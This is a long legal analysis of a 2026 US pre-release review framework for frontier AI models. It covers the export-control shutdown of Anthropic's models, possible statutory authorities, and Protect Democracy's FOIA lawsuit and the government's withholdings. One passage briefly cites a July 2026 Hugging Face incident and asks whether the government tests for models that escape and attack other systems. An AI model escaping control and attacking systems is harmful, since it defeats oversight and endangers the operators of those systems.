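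The second premise fits Anthropic's case well. Officials asked it to pause, and when it did not, they sent the directive. Anthropic then made commitments about future models, and Lutnick kept the threat of new controls in case it broke them. Other developers could infer that refusing a request risks an order. For OpenAI the evidence is circumstantial, because no account of its talks describes a threat. The premise also doesn't explain why the government stopped Fable 5 after reviewing it before release. Anthropic was therefore not being punished for refusing a review, and joining the framework may not protect a developer from the same treatment.

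Two Supreme Court decisions on informal pressure bear on the third premise. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what action they had taken. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The commission argued that it had only given advice and had no power to punish anyone, but the Court held that its system of informal censorship violated the Constitution.

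In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator, had pressed insurers to cut ties with it and had offered one of them leniency over unrelated violations in return. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. Officials may try to persuade, but they may not use the threat of government power to punish or suppress speech. To tell the difference, courts look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

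By those measures, the government's request to OpenAI is a borderline case. Lutnick's department had obvious power over the company and had just used it on a competitor. But OpenAI called it a request, and its wording is not public, so a judge would want to see the letters and emails. A judge would also want to see the framework. If it stated what happens to developers who decline, that would be better evidence than anything now public.

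Both decisions concern speech, however, so critics can't simply apply them to AI reviews. A developer would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is protected expression. It could cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls on encryption software in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But selling access to a model on a company's own servers is quite different from publishing code, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

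A developer that could show the government retaliated against it for its opinions would have a more direct claim. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally in labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, because it did so to punish the company for criticising the government (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In a separate case in September, a divided federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The Washington court's decisions bind the judge in Legion's case, who would therefore probably defer more to the government on a security-based AI measure than Lin would.

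The fourth premise is sound, but it rests on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which explains why the president needs legal authority to give a command, rather than on *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, which help to show when a request has become one. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

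On the evidence so far, the critics are right that what happened to Anthropic in June was compulsory, but they have not shown that the August framework works the same way.

### Which laws could support the framework

In October the agencies withheld a record on the framework's legal authority, so outsiders can only compare what the framework reportedly does with what existing laws allow.

#### Export-control law

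The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The government does not publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

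Mayer Brown reported that Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited both a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the government had a factual basis for worrying about those services, but knew of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

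How much the Act covers depends on what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought a model's weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. The government could also argue that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. The hardest argument to make is that any foreign use of the model is an export. BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export controls. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, presumably because lawmakers thought existing law didn't adequately cover it.

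Even on a generous reading, the Act is a poor basis for the whole framework. It could let the government restrict foreign access and attach conditions to licences, but it does not directly let officials test a model for 30 days before release or decide which American companies get it first. As the June shutdown showed, a control on foreigners can also stop access for Americans if a developer cannot tell them apart. Officials invoked the Act for the June directive but have not publicly invoked it for the framework. The June order's disclaimer does not address export controls, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out, so BIS could send another letter.

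#### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs. It lets the president demand information from companies and require them to put certain government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked that requirement on his first day back in office.

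The Act could support compulsory reporting, and perhaps a contract that gives the government priority access to a model. Using it to delay a public release would be a stretch. The Act also lets the president allocate scarce materials and services. That power might in theory cover the choice of trusted partners, but the Act restricts its use in the civilian market. Officials have not publicly cited the Act as a basis for the framework, and a compulsory order under it would be hard to reconcile with calling the framework voluntary.

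#### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Its researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards in June and found them extremely strong, according to Anthropic. Federal law has long allowed government laboratories to do joint research with companies, and that authority is the least controversial legal basis for the technical part of the framework.

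An agreement with a developer that signs it can set out who sees the model, for how long, and how the government must protect it, but it doesn't bind other developers. The government can use the agreement to postpone a release or choose customers only if the developer accepts those terms. The 30-day reviews could plausibly run entirely on such agreements, since the June order gives CAISI's parent agency a role. Officials have not said whether they do.

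#### The president's authority over agencies

The Constitution lets the president direct executive agencies in using the powers they already have. Trump relied on this authority in the June order. It is the only one of the four possible bases the government has visibly used for the framework, and it is enough for officials to meet developers, coordinate their work and make them an offer.

Officials would need a statute to bind a developer that refuses, and some lawmakers want to give them one. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would require the Energy Department to run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call (2026). Anthropic also supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, if the process is transparent and fair. Under such a law, the government would no longer need companies' consent, and a developer could cite published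 rules when contesting a decision.

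## What did Protect Democracy ask for, and why did it say the matter could not wait?

In its requests of 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy asked each of the four agencies for six categories of records:

1. the complete text of the framework;
2. any records that identify companies taking part in the framework, or companies that officials invited or considered;
3. any records that identify the legal authority for the framework;
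4. any records that identify the terms on which industry takes part in GOLD EAGLE;
5. any records that identify companies taking part in GOLD EAGLE, or companies that officials invited or considered;
6. any records that identify the legal authority for GOLD EAGLE.

Protect Democracy also asked for records of how each agency handled the request, such as the search terms it used. Requesters can use these records to show that an agency searched badly.

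Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the brief supporting its motion for a preliminary injunction, calls the requests narrow. That is true of the first category, which is a single document. The others are wider, because "any records" includes emails, text messages and meeting notes, even an email asking a colleague whether to invite a certain company. An agency would have to search many people's accounts to find everything, so ONCD's remark about limited resources was not absurd.

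Protect Democracy's case is stronger because it does not seek the classified benchmarks and thresholds. An agency with no classified material to review can answer faster and has less reason to rely on Exemption 1. But the group first stated this exclusion in the complaint. Its August letters ask for the framework's "complete text", so if that text repeats a classified threshold, Protect Democracy would have to accept a copy with the threshold blacked out.

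The August request may also miss some of the trusted partners, because it asks for the names of companies involved in the framework, and a trusted partner could be a university or a foreign government. The request is even less likely to cover the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June. The Commerce Department chose them under export controls, five weeks before officials finished the framework, so an agency could reasonably treat that list as outside the request.

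### What the agencies did in August

ONCD sent its "more than 20 days" reply on 17 August, the deadline for deciding whether to expedite the request. It promised to release the records "immediately" after reviewing them, subject to FOIA's exemptions, but did not mention expedited processing or the fee waiver. El-Mallawany (2026), the Protect Democracy lawyer who signed the requests, gave the court a copy of the reply in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*.

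In her appeal, El-Mallawany called the letter "an effective denial" of expedited processing. That is a fair reading, since an agency that expects to miss the ordinary deadline is not expediting the request. If a judge disagreed, ONCD would still have failed to make a decision within the 10 days, which FOIA also lets a requester challenge. The appeal was probably unnecessary, because the federal trial court in Washington held in *ACLU v. Department of Justice* (2004) that a requester can challenge a refusal to expedite in court without first appealing to the agency.

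BIS and the Treasury sent nothing, apart from an automatic confirmation of the BIS request from the government's FOIA portal. OSTP had asked Protect Democracy to resend its request because the office does not accept email attachments, and El-Mallawany pasted the text into an email eight days later.

Those eight days weaken the case against OSTP a little, because pasting a letter into an email takes only a few minutes and the group was telling four agencies that every week mattered.

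### What the group asked the court to order

The complaint has one count on expedited processing (Count I) and one on the missing records (Count II). Protect Democracy proposed 15 September as the deadline for the searches and 30 September for the records and the Vaughn index.

The group chose 30 September because CISA 2015 was then due to expire that day. The date was also 37 business days after the requests, nearly twice the ordinary limit of 20. It was still ambitious, because the 20-day limit covers only the decision on what to release, and the agencies would have had 29 days after the suit was filed.

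A lawsuit at its normal pace would have taken far longer than that, so Protect Democracy needed a preliminary injunction. A judge weighs four factors before granting one:

1. whether the party asking for the injunction is likely to win;
2. whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. whether the injunction would substantially injure others;
4. whether the injunction would serve the public interest.

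To show that it was likely to win, Protect Democracy had to show that it was likely to establish a right to expedited processing. That required it to be "primarily engaged in disseminating information" and the public to urgently need to know about something the government was doing. The first requirement was easy to meet because judges in the same court had accepted in 2017 and 2020 that the group qualifies, and El-Mallawany reported that its newsletter has more than 48,000 subscribers.

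Protect Democracy argued that delay would cause irreparable harm because a debate in Congress or in public "cannot be restarted or wound back", quoting an earlier ruling. If the records arrived after the debate ended, the group could still publish them, but nobody could use them to influence the outcome.

The other two factors are less contentious. The government had shown the framework to companies within days of finishing it, so giving the same document to a requester would take little work. Protect Democracy admitted that putting its request first might delay other people's FOIA requests. In *Brennan Center for Justice v. Department of Commerce* (2020), the judge accepted the same kind of delay because the circumstances were extraordinary. Judges also usually presume that the public benefits when an agency obeys FOIA.

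### The test for urgency

The main legal dispute was therefore about urgency. The leading case is *Al-Fayed v. CIA* (2001), in which Mohamed Al-Fayed, the owner of Harrods, sought American intelligence records about the deaths of his son Dodi and Princess Diana. The federal appeals court in Washington asked three questions:

1. Does the request concern a matter of current exigency to the American public?
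2. Would a delayed response compromise a significant recognised interest?
3. Does the request concern federal government activity?

Al-Fayed lost because the crash had happened more than two years before the requests and he could not show that it was still an unfolding story in the United States. The judges also warned against granting expedited processing too generously, because each expedited request delays the others.

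Protect Democracy could easily meet two parts of this test, because federal officials had written the framework and the press was covering it heavily. The group also cited the administration's own statements about the subject's importance. For example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called GOLD EAGLE "the vanguard of America's cyber defense".

The question about delay was harder to answer because news coverage shows that people are interested in a subject, but not that they need the records by a certain date. Protect Democracy therefore had to name decisions that people would soon make without the records.

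### The three grounds of urgency

#### The CISA 2015 deadline

Protect Democracy argued that Congress should know how GOLD EAGLE works before deciding whether to renew the liability protections it depends on. Those protections were due to expire on a fixed date, which supported the claim of urgency. The stopgap funding bill soon moved that date to 11 December, but the lawyers had expected an extension and argued that the debate would still be urgent. El-Mallawany wrote that the extension would leave Congress "only a few weeks of legislative time".

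The expiry of CISA 2015 gives Congress a reason to want categories 4 to 6 quickly, but not the text of the framework, because the law has no obvious connection with a government review of a model before release.

#### Models passing through review

Protect Democracy said it needed the framework urgently because AI development moves quickly. It alleged in the complaint that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, and that officials apply the framework anew each time. By the time an ordinary lawsuit ended, several more models would have come out under rules that outsiders could not check.

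The group had no direct evidence that any model had gone through the framework by 1 September. It made the allegation "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove. Developers were releasing models quickly, but sources told Axios later that month that companies still did not know how to approach the government for a review. This argument also makes it hard to set a deadline, because if every release is a reason to hurry, no date matters more than another. The group conceded in the complaint that this kind of urgency "does not depend on any single date".

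#### Decisions outside the federal government

The third ground in the complaint was based on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Protect Democracy argued that safety researchers needed to know whether the government tests for models that escape and attack other systems. The memorandum mentions the incident under the second ground instead, and its third ground concerns legislators, investors and businesses that had to make decisions without seeing the framework.

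The group supported this last argument with declarations, which are written statements signed under penalty of perjury. These may be of limited help because FOIA requires a judge reviewing a refusal to expedite to rely on the record the agency had when it decided. Protect Democracy's August letters had told the agencies about the June shutdown, the press coverage and CISA 2015, but not about investors, state legislation or Hugging Face. The witnesses signed the declarations about two weeks after ONCD's reply. A judge could still use them to assess irreparable harm and the public interest.

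### What the witnesses said delay would cost

Apart from El-Mallawany, five people gave declarations: a journalist, a state senator, two investors and the head of a software company. None works for the government or a frontier model developer. A judge deciding on an injunction looks mainly at harm to the party that asked for it, but most of the harm these five describe would fall on them, not on Protect Democracy. Their evidence therefore mostly helps to show that the public needed the records.

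#### A journalist who could not check official claims

Justin Hendrix, the editor of the nonprofit news site Tech Policy Press, is the witness whose work is closest to Protect Democracy's own. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), he said that reporters could not compare officials' statements about the framework with its text, or tell readers which companies were part of it. They had to rely on anonymous sources, who risked breaking confidentiality by talking. His site had covered classified programmes before, but never an unclassified set of rules that the government had shown only to a few private companies.

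Hendrix also wanted to investigate whether the government had favoured insiders or benefactors. Protect Democracy had raised a similar concern in its August letters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report on the president's close interest in companies' political donations. Neither Hendrix nor Protect Democracy offered evidence that donations had affected any decision about a model. Hendrix wrote that journalists could not find out whether favouritism had occurred, and that he was not claiming it had.

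#### A state senator with a vote coming up

*Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (Becker, 2026) described SB 813, a bill that California's legislature was considering. The bill would create a state commission on AI standards and let the state designate independent organisations to assess AI systems for safety. Certification would be voluntary for developers, as the federal framework is. The legislature had published every version of the bill's text.

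Becker wanted to know whether the state's standards would complement the federal ones or clash with them. "The Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see," he wrote. He added that federal officials had reportedly suggested federal law might override state AI laws, although the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on them.

Becker's concern is reasonable, but the timing undermines it as a reason for an injunction. He signed the declaration on 30 August, and Protect Democracy filed its motion on 1 September. California's constitution prevents the legislature from passing most bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year, so unless SB 813 fell under an exception, a court order could not have informed the final votes. Becker also said that officials would need the information later to put any new law into effect, and that point still stood.

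#### Investors who could not price the risk

Tom Chavez is a founding partner of super{set}, a San Francisco firm that starts and funds AI companies. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, Chavez (2026) said his firm was about to finance two young companies and form a third before an ordinary FOIA request would produce any records. Such companies usually build on other developers' frontier models, so a rule that restricts a model can ruin a business that is not named in the rule.

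Chavez had built companies under strict privacy laws in Europe and the United States, and said that published rules had created business for some of them. He objected to rules that nobody could read. He also argued that a late release could not repair the damage, because a company that investors decide not to found "is simply never founded". He contrasted this with the Trump administration's tariffs, for which businesses could later claim refunds.

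The other investor, Griff Bohm of Juniper Ventures, is perhaps the most useful witness for Protect Democracy because he likes the policy. His firm funds companies that test AI systems and check that they comply with rules. According to the Protect Democracy memorandum, Bohm said that "submitting models for review prior to release is a good idea" and that he supports a regime much like the current one. He objects only to the secrecy. A company that sells testing tools needs to know what the government tests for, and if it guesses wrong, it loses a development cycle. He said that investors can put a price on a burdensome rule, but only if they know what the rule is.

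Both investors show that the information would be valuable, but they are less convincing about the need for it by 30 September. Investors make such decisions all year, so any date a judge picked would come too late for some deals and in time for others.

#### A company that had already lost access

Rothrock (2026), the chief executive of Legion LegalTech, said in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* that two of his engineers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable on 12 June, and that he had four large projects under way himself. The company had no warning and went 18 days without the model. If it had already launched a product that depended on Fable 5, its customers, who are lawyers with court deadlines, would have lost that product overnight. Legion dropped its lawsuit over the directive after the government lifted the controls, so that case will not settle whether the directive was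 lawful.

Rothrock said he now had to decide whether to move part of his small team from product development to building backups, such as systems that can switch to another developer's model. He could not tell whether this would be prudent or wasteful without knowing what might trigger another shutdown.

He might not find out from the framework, because BIS used export controls to stop Fable 5 and could do so again regardless of the framework's terms. Rothrock may also have confused the two in another passage, where he wrote that about 100 organisations reportedly get covered models before release. Becker, Chavez and Hendrix all gave that figure for the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June.

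His experience with FOIA supports the motion more directly. In mid-June, Rothrock sent several agencies requests about the export controls and asked them to expedite. The first agency to answer took 58 days to refuse, although the law allows 10, and others had not answered by the end of August. Protect Democracy could expect similar treatment without a court order.

### When judges have granted such motions

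Protect Democracy's lawyers admitted that preliminary injunctions "are not common in FOIA litigation", then listed several that judges had granted, but not the motions that failed. The table compares some successful and failed motions, all from federal courts in Washington.

| Case | Records | Reason for the hurry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leadership Conference on Civil Rights v. Gonzales* (2005) | How the Justice Department handled voting-rights violations | Parts of the Voting Rights Act were due to expire | Granted |
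| *Brennan Center v. Commerce* (2020) | The census | The census and the reallocation of House seats would soon be over | Granted |
| *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2026) | The department's attempts to get voter data from election officials | Elections were approaching | Granted |
| *Protect Democracy v. Department of Defense* (2017) | The legal basis for a missile strike on Syria | The president might order more strikes | Faster processing, but no fixed date |
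| *CREW v. US DOGE Service* (2025) | The work of the cost-cutting unit | Congress was about to vote on government funding | Faster processing, but not by the date requested |
| *Al-Fayed v. CIA* (2001) | The deaths of Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed | None that the court accepted | Refused |
| *EPIC v. Department of Justice* (2014) | Government surveillance of communications | A continuing public debate | Refused |

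In the three successful cases, the records would have lost much of their value after a known event. The judge in *Brennan Center* wrote that the harm "would be beyond remediation" because the census would be over. CREW, a government watchdog, persuaded the court in 2026 with a similar argument about elections.

The 2005 case helps Protect Democracy most because it also concerned a law that was due to expire. The judge treated the expiry as imminent even though it was more than a year and a half away. Protect Democracy had a few weeks before the law in its case expired, or a little over three months after the extension. On that precedent, the GOLD EAGLE half of its request looks strong.

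The framework half of the request looks more like the cases lower in the table. In *EPIC*, a privacy group wanted surveillance records during a public debate about surveillance, and the Justice Department had already agreed to expedite the request. Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, now on the Supreme Court, refused to order the department to produce the records immediately. She held that a requester can sue an agency that misses the 20-day deadline, but that the agency does not automatically have to produce the records by that date. Protect Democracy cited an earlier ruling, which the same group won in 2006, in which another judge presumed that an agency should finish an expedited request within 20 days. Neither ruling binds other judges.

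Protect Democracy's 2017 case is probably the best guide to what it could have won. The judge agreed that the public urgently needed to know the legal basis for the Syria strike, and ordered the agencies to expedite the request. But he would not set a deadline, partly because a rushed agency might release protected information by mistake. Based on the record in August, Protect Democracy had a good chance of winning expedited processing for both halves of its request, but a much weaker claim to receive the framework by 30 September.

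### Why speed does not decide what comes out

Winning the motion in full would not have guaranteed Protect Democracy any records. Expedited processing moves a request up the queue, but the same nine exemptions still apply. Protect Democracy accepted this in its proposed order, which would have required the agencies to produce only "non-exempt records". An agency could have fully complied by withholding everything on 30 September and giving its reasons in a Vaughn index.

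The memorandum says little about exemptions. It assumes that the framework was unclassified, based on the White House official's remark to Axios and the fact that companies had seen it. If that was right, Exemption 1 would not apply, but the agencies could still have claimed others. The judge could decide whether the request should move faster without settling these questions.

Earlier requesters have won faster processing, only to be denied records or wait years for a ruling on them. A year after Protect Democracy won expedited processing in the Syria case, the same judge let the government withhold a memo on the legal basis for the strike. EPIC won its 20-day order for records on the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping in February 2006. In late 2008, the judge was still arranging to read the main legal memos in private to decide whether the government could keep them secret.

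The agencies finished their search and gave their reasons for withholding on 30 October, 12 weeks after the requests and a month after the date Protect Democracy had proposed. That probably ends the dispute about speed, because FOIA bars a court from reviewing a refusal to expedite once the agency has given a complete response. If the October letter counts as a complete response, only Count II is left, and the agencies have to justify each exemption they claimed.

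## What did the government agree to produce, and what did it withhold?

By 15 September, two weeks after Protect Democracy sued, OSTP had handed over 132 heavily redacted pages of records. Protect Democracy posted them under a file name that marked them as OSTP's first production, so the group presumably expected more. El-Mallawany, its lead lawyer, told Marcus that she expected to "reach agreement on a production schedule very soon".

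### The September agreement

The two sides filed a joint status report that same day. In this kind of filing, the parties tell the judge what they have agreed and what they still dispute. Protect Democracy used it to narrow its request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

1. the text of the framework that an official had reportedly described as complete by 1 August;
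2. records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE;
3. the documents that identify the trusted partners under the framework;
4. records that identify the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

Protect Democracy's new list left out the companies that take part in GOLD EAGLE and those that officials only invited or considered. The group also stopped asking which developers had joined the framework. In exchange, it asked for the trusted partners directly. That fixed a weakness in the August wording, which covered only companies.

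Requesters and agencies often make this sort of bargain once a case is in court. The agency avoids searching the email of everyone who worked on the subject, and the requester gets an answer sooner. The four agencies eventually listed only 30 records, and the request's original wording would almost certainly have covered far more.

The administration may not have broken the September agreement by refusing to produce key documents, though The Information reported that it refused "despite" the agreement. In FOIA cases, agreeing to "produce" records by a certain date usually means agreeing to process them by then and release whatever is not exempt. Agencies rarely give up their exemptions in an agreement about timing. If the September agreement was of the usual kind, the government could comply by processing the records on time, even if it withheld all of them as exempt.

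Protect Democracy would still have had reason to feel unfairly treated, because it dropped parts of its request and didn't receive any pages of the rest. FOIA allows it to request the dropped material again at any time, but the agencies would then have a new 20-day deadline.

Nobody has reported a ruling on the motion for a preliminary injunction, and the agreement probably made one unnecessary. A requester who agrees on a schedule with the agencies usually withdraws such a motion or asks the judge to put it on hold. Protect Democracy did get one thing it had asked for in the motion, a Vaughn index, though a month later than it had proposed. That is still early for FOIA litigation, because agencies ordinarily don't have to provide an index until they ask the judge to decide the case.

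### The letter and index of 30 October

ONCD sent its letter and the index on behalf of all four defendants on Friday 30 October, and Protect Democracy posted both. The table shows the index as Bot Mutiny described it.

| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
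| 28 messages to AI labs (27 emails and a letter from the Commerce Department) that identify trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

ONCD argues that Exemption 1 applies because disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It cites CISA 2015 as the statute for Exemption 3 and uses Exemption 4 for confidential business information. Under Exemption 5, it claims privileges for communications with the president, internal deliberations and lawyers' advice.

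The government numbered the pages in sequence, with what lawyers call Bates numbers, but gave page 022 to two different records. The entries in the index therefore add up to 61 pages instead of the 60 in the letter. The mistake is trivial, but Protect Democracy needs accurate descriptions because it has to argue about these records without seeing them.

ONCD also wrote that it could not separate out anything for release. Protect Democracy had anticipated this answer in August, when its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to state what proportion of each document was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through it. The requests cited *Mead Data Central v. Department of the Air Force* (1977), in which the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency must do more than assert that it can't separate the exempt parts from the rest. The messages to the labs are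 an obvious place to apply that rule, because an email that names partners presumably also has a date, a greeting and some standard wording.

### What the index adds about the framework

The framework's date, a day before the deadline, bears out what a White House official told Axios in August.

The June order gives the framework at least nine subjects to cover, so the seven-page document has less than a page for each on average. This makes it easier to believe the people who told reporters that the framework did not define "state of the art" or explain whom a developer should contact. A text this short would also leave many decisions to the officials who apply it, so even a full release might not explain how they make them.

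The government listed only one version of the framework. The agencies' search found a message from 17 September, so it might also have found any revised framework from August or early September. That it found none suggests officials had not formally rewritten the text by then, although some attendees at the August meeting had expected it to change. This is weak evidence, because the narrowed request described the text completed by 1 August, and an agency could reasonably have left out a later version.

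### Officials cleared partners before the framework existed

The earliest message to a lab about trusted partners is from 25 June, 23 days after Trump signed the June order and 36 days before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving organisations for early access while still writing the rules. They may have worked from a draft or decided case by case.

The day after that message, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain partners use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again. The message could concern either model. The index describes the access as pre-release, which fits GPT-5.6 a little better, because OpenAI had not yet released that model to anyone, while some partners had access to Mythos 5 before the June shutdown. The Commerce Department letter, however, may well be the one in which Lutnick restored access to Mythos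 5.

The government treated the June messages as covered by a request about trusted partners "under the framework", though it could have argued that they weren't, because no framework existed in June. By listing them, it suggested that the June approvals and the August framework are part of the same arrangement.

The listing matters to the dispute over whether the framework is voluntary. If the framework is a continuation of the directive that shut down Anthropic's models on 12 June, the government will find it harder to treat the two as unconnected. But agencies are supposed to read FOIA requests broadly, and the person who compiled the index may not have been thinking about policy, so a judge would be unlikely to treat the listing as an admission.

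It is also odd that these partners were described as having access to a "covered model", because the agencies had until 1 August to develop the classified tests that determine which models are covered. Either the tests were ready more than five weeks early, or officials were using the term in June for models that nobody had formally designated. The second seems more likely, given how quickly events moved that month.

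The last message, from 17 September, is evidence that the process was still running after officials finished the framework. Eight days earlier, sources had told Axios that companies still did not know how to approach the government, but at least one lab evidently did. Until the October letter, outsiders had only anonymous accounts and Protect Democracy's own allegation as evidence of any activity under the framework. But the index confirms only that officials were clearing partners, and it lists nothing about the 30-day reviews.

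#### How the partners seem to have been chosen

In the index, the government said it withheld the names because officials derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. This indicates that a lab starts the process by sending ONCD a list of its customers, and officials then clear some or all of them. OpenAI described its own release similarly, saying it had proposed names and the government had given feedback.

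If that is the normal procedure, an organisation that is not already a customer of the lab may have little chance of becoming a trusted partner. A rural hospital that has never bought anything from OpenAI would not be on OpenAI's list, although the June order mentions rural hospitals as the kind of organisation that should get better cybersecurity tools. Officials might add other organisations to the list, which the word "derived" allows.

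The number of partners remains unknown. The 28 messages span exactly 12 weeks and average just over one and a half pages each, but a single message could clear one company or a hundred. Several messages might also concern the same partners, for instance if a lab asked to add a second model.

### The record on legal authority is older than the order

The government identified only one record, the draft executive order of 24 May, as covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Trump signed the final order nine days later.

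Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The withheld draft is from three days after the rejection, so it is probably one of the revisions that officials made to win Trump's approval. BGR described the order he signed on 2 June as scaled back.

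The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law allows and routinely checks proposed executive orders before a president signs them. An exchange about legal authority, like the one between that office and ONCD, is therefore normal in drafting almost any order. The exchange could show why the lawyers thought the president could tell agencies to set up a voluntary review.

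It could not assess the framework itself, which officials finished nearly ten weeks later, or GOLD EAGLE as the White House announced it on 14 July. It also predates the export-control directive against Anthropic, so it can't explain how the government's power to shut down a model relates to a framework the government calls voluntary.

Several things could explain why the agencies listed no later record. Officials may have thought that a voluntary scheme needed no further legal analysis once Trump had signed the order. A later memo may exist in the files of the White House Counsel or the Justice Department, neither of which Protect Democracy sued. Or the agencies may have read the request narrowly and stopped at the first record that fitted. The gap weakens any suggestion that these four agencies hold a detailed opinion on the framework's legal basis, though it does not prove that the framework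 has none.

Parts of the withheld draft may already be public. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes text from the version that Trump shelved. That text already used the term "covered frontier models" and had a provision, similar to one in the signed order, on getting cybersecurity tools to operators such as rural hospitals. A provision that appears in both versions was probably also in the 24 May draft. Outsiders have not seen the lawyers' discussion.

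### The missing terms of GOLD EAGLE

Protect Democracy asked for the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, but the index lists no such record. This half of the request had the stronger claim to urgency because CISA 2015 was due to expire. The draft order was the only record the government released or listed as withheld in response to this half.

The absence is surprising, since the White House said in July that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports. The Treasury runs the clearinghouse and is a defendant, so any written terms would most likely be in its files. There may be no written terms, since reports come in through VINCE, the system at Carnegie Mellon University, and companies may simply accept that system's existing conditions. Or the terms might be in documents from an agency that Protect Democracy did not sue, such as the Department of Homeland Security.

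The government has not claimed an exemption to explain this gap, so Protect Democracy would have to argue that the agencies' search was inadequate. In *Weisberg v. Department of Justice* (1983), the appeals court in Washington required a search "reasonably calculated to uncover all relevant documents". Agencies normally try to prove this with a sworn description of where they looked and which keywords they used. The same court held in *Iturralde v. Comptroller of the Currency* (2003) that failing to find one particular document does not by itself make a search inadequate. Protect Democracy's case would be stronger with evidence that the terms exist, such as a statement from a company that had received them.

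### The state of the case on 6 November 2026

When Bot Mutiny reported on the letter on 6 November, it had found no court ruling on the government's grounds. The government was still withholding the 30 records in full and had not published the framework's text.

If Protect Democracy contests the withholdings, the agencies would usually ask next for summary judgment, a decision on the written evidence without a trial. They would have to support the index with sworn declarations, and Protect Democracy could respond with its own motion. It might also narrow the dispute again, for example by setting aside the lawyers' discussion to focus on the seven pages of the framework.

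## Can the text of the framework lawfully be kept secret?

The government claims Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for the seven-page framework. Any one of these, if valid, is enough to withhold a passage, so Protect Democracy has to defeat all three to obtain it. Exemption 1, for classified information, is the hardest to defeat because judges rarely overrule officials on national security. The Exemption 3 claim looks weak for almost any passage, and the Exemption 5 claim looks weak because the framework is a finished document that companies have read.

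### Exemption 1: is the framework properly classified?

Exemption 1 covers records that are "specifically authorized under criteria established by an Executive order to be kept secret" in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. They must also be "in fact properly classified" under that order. In a 2025 case about surveillance records, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) applied Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The order sets four conditions for classifying information:

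1. an official with the authority to classify information must make the decision;
2. the government must own, produce or control the information;
3. the information must belong to one of eight categories, such as intelligence methods or technological matters relating to national security;
4. the official must determine that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

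The framework easily meets the second condition. It could plausibly meet the third, since it concerns technology that can break into computer systems. Whether it meets the first depends on who classified it. Obama's 2009 list of officials who can classify information included the Treasury Secretary but not the National Cyber Director, because Congress did not create that post until 2021. Presidents can add officials to the list, so the omission may not matter, but the government should be able to name the person who classified the framework.

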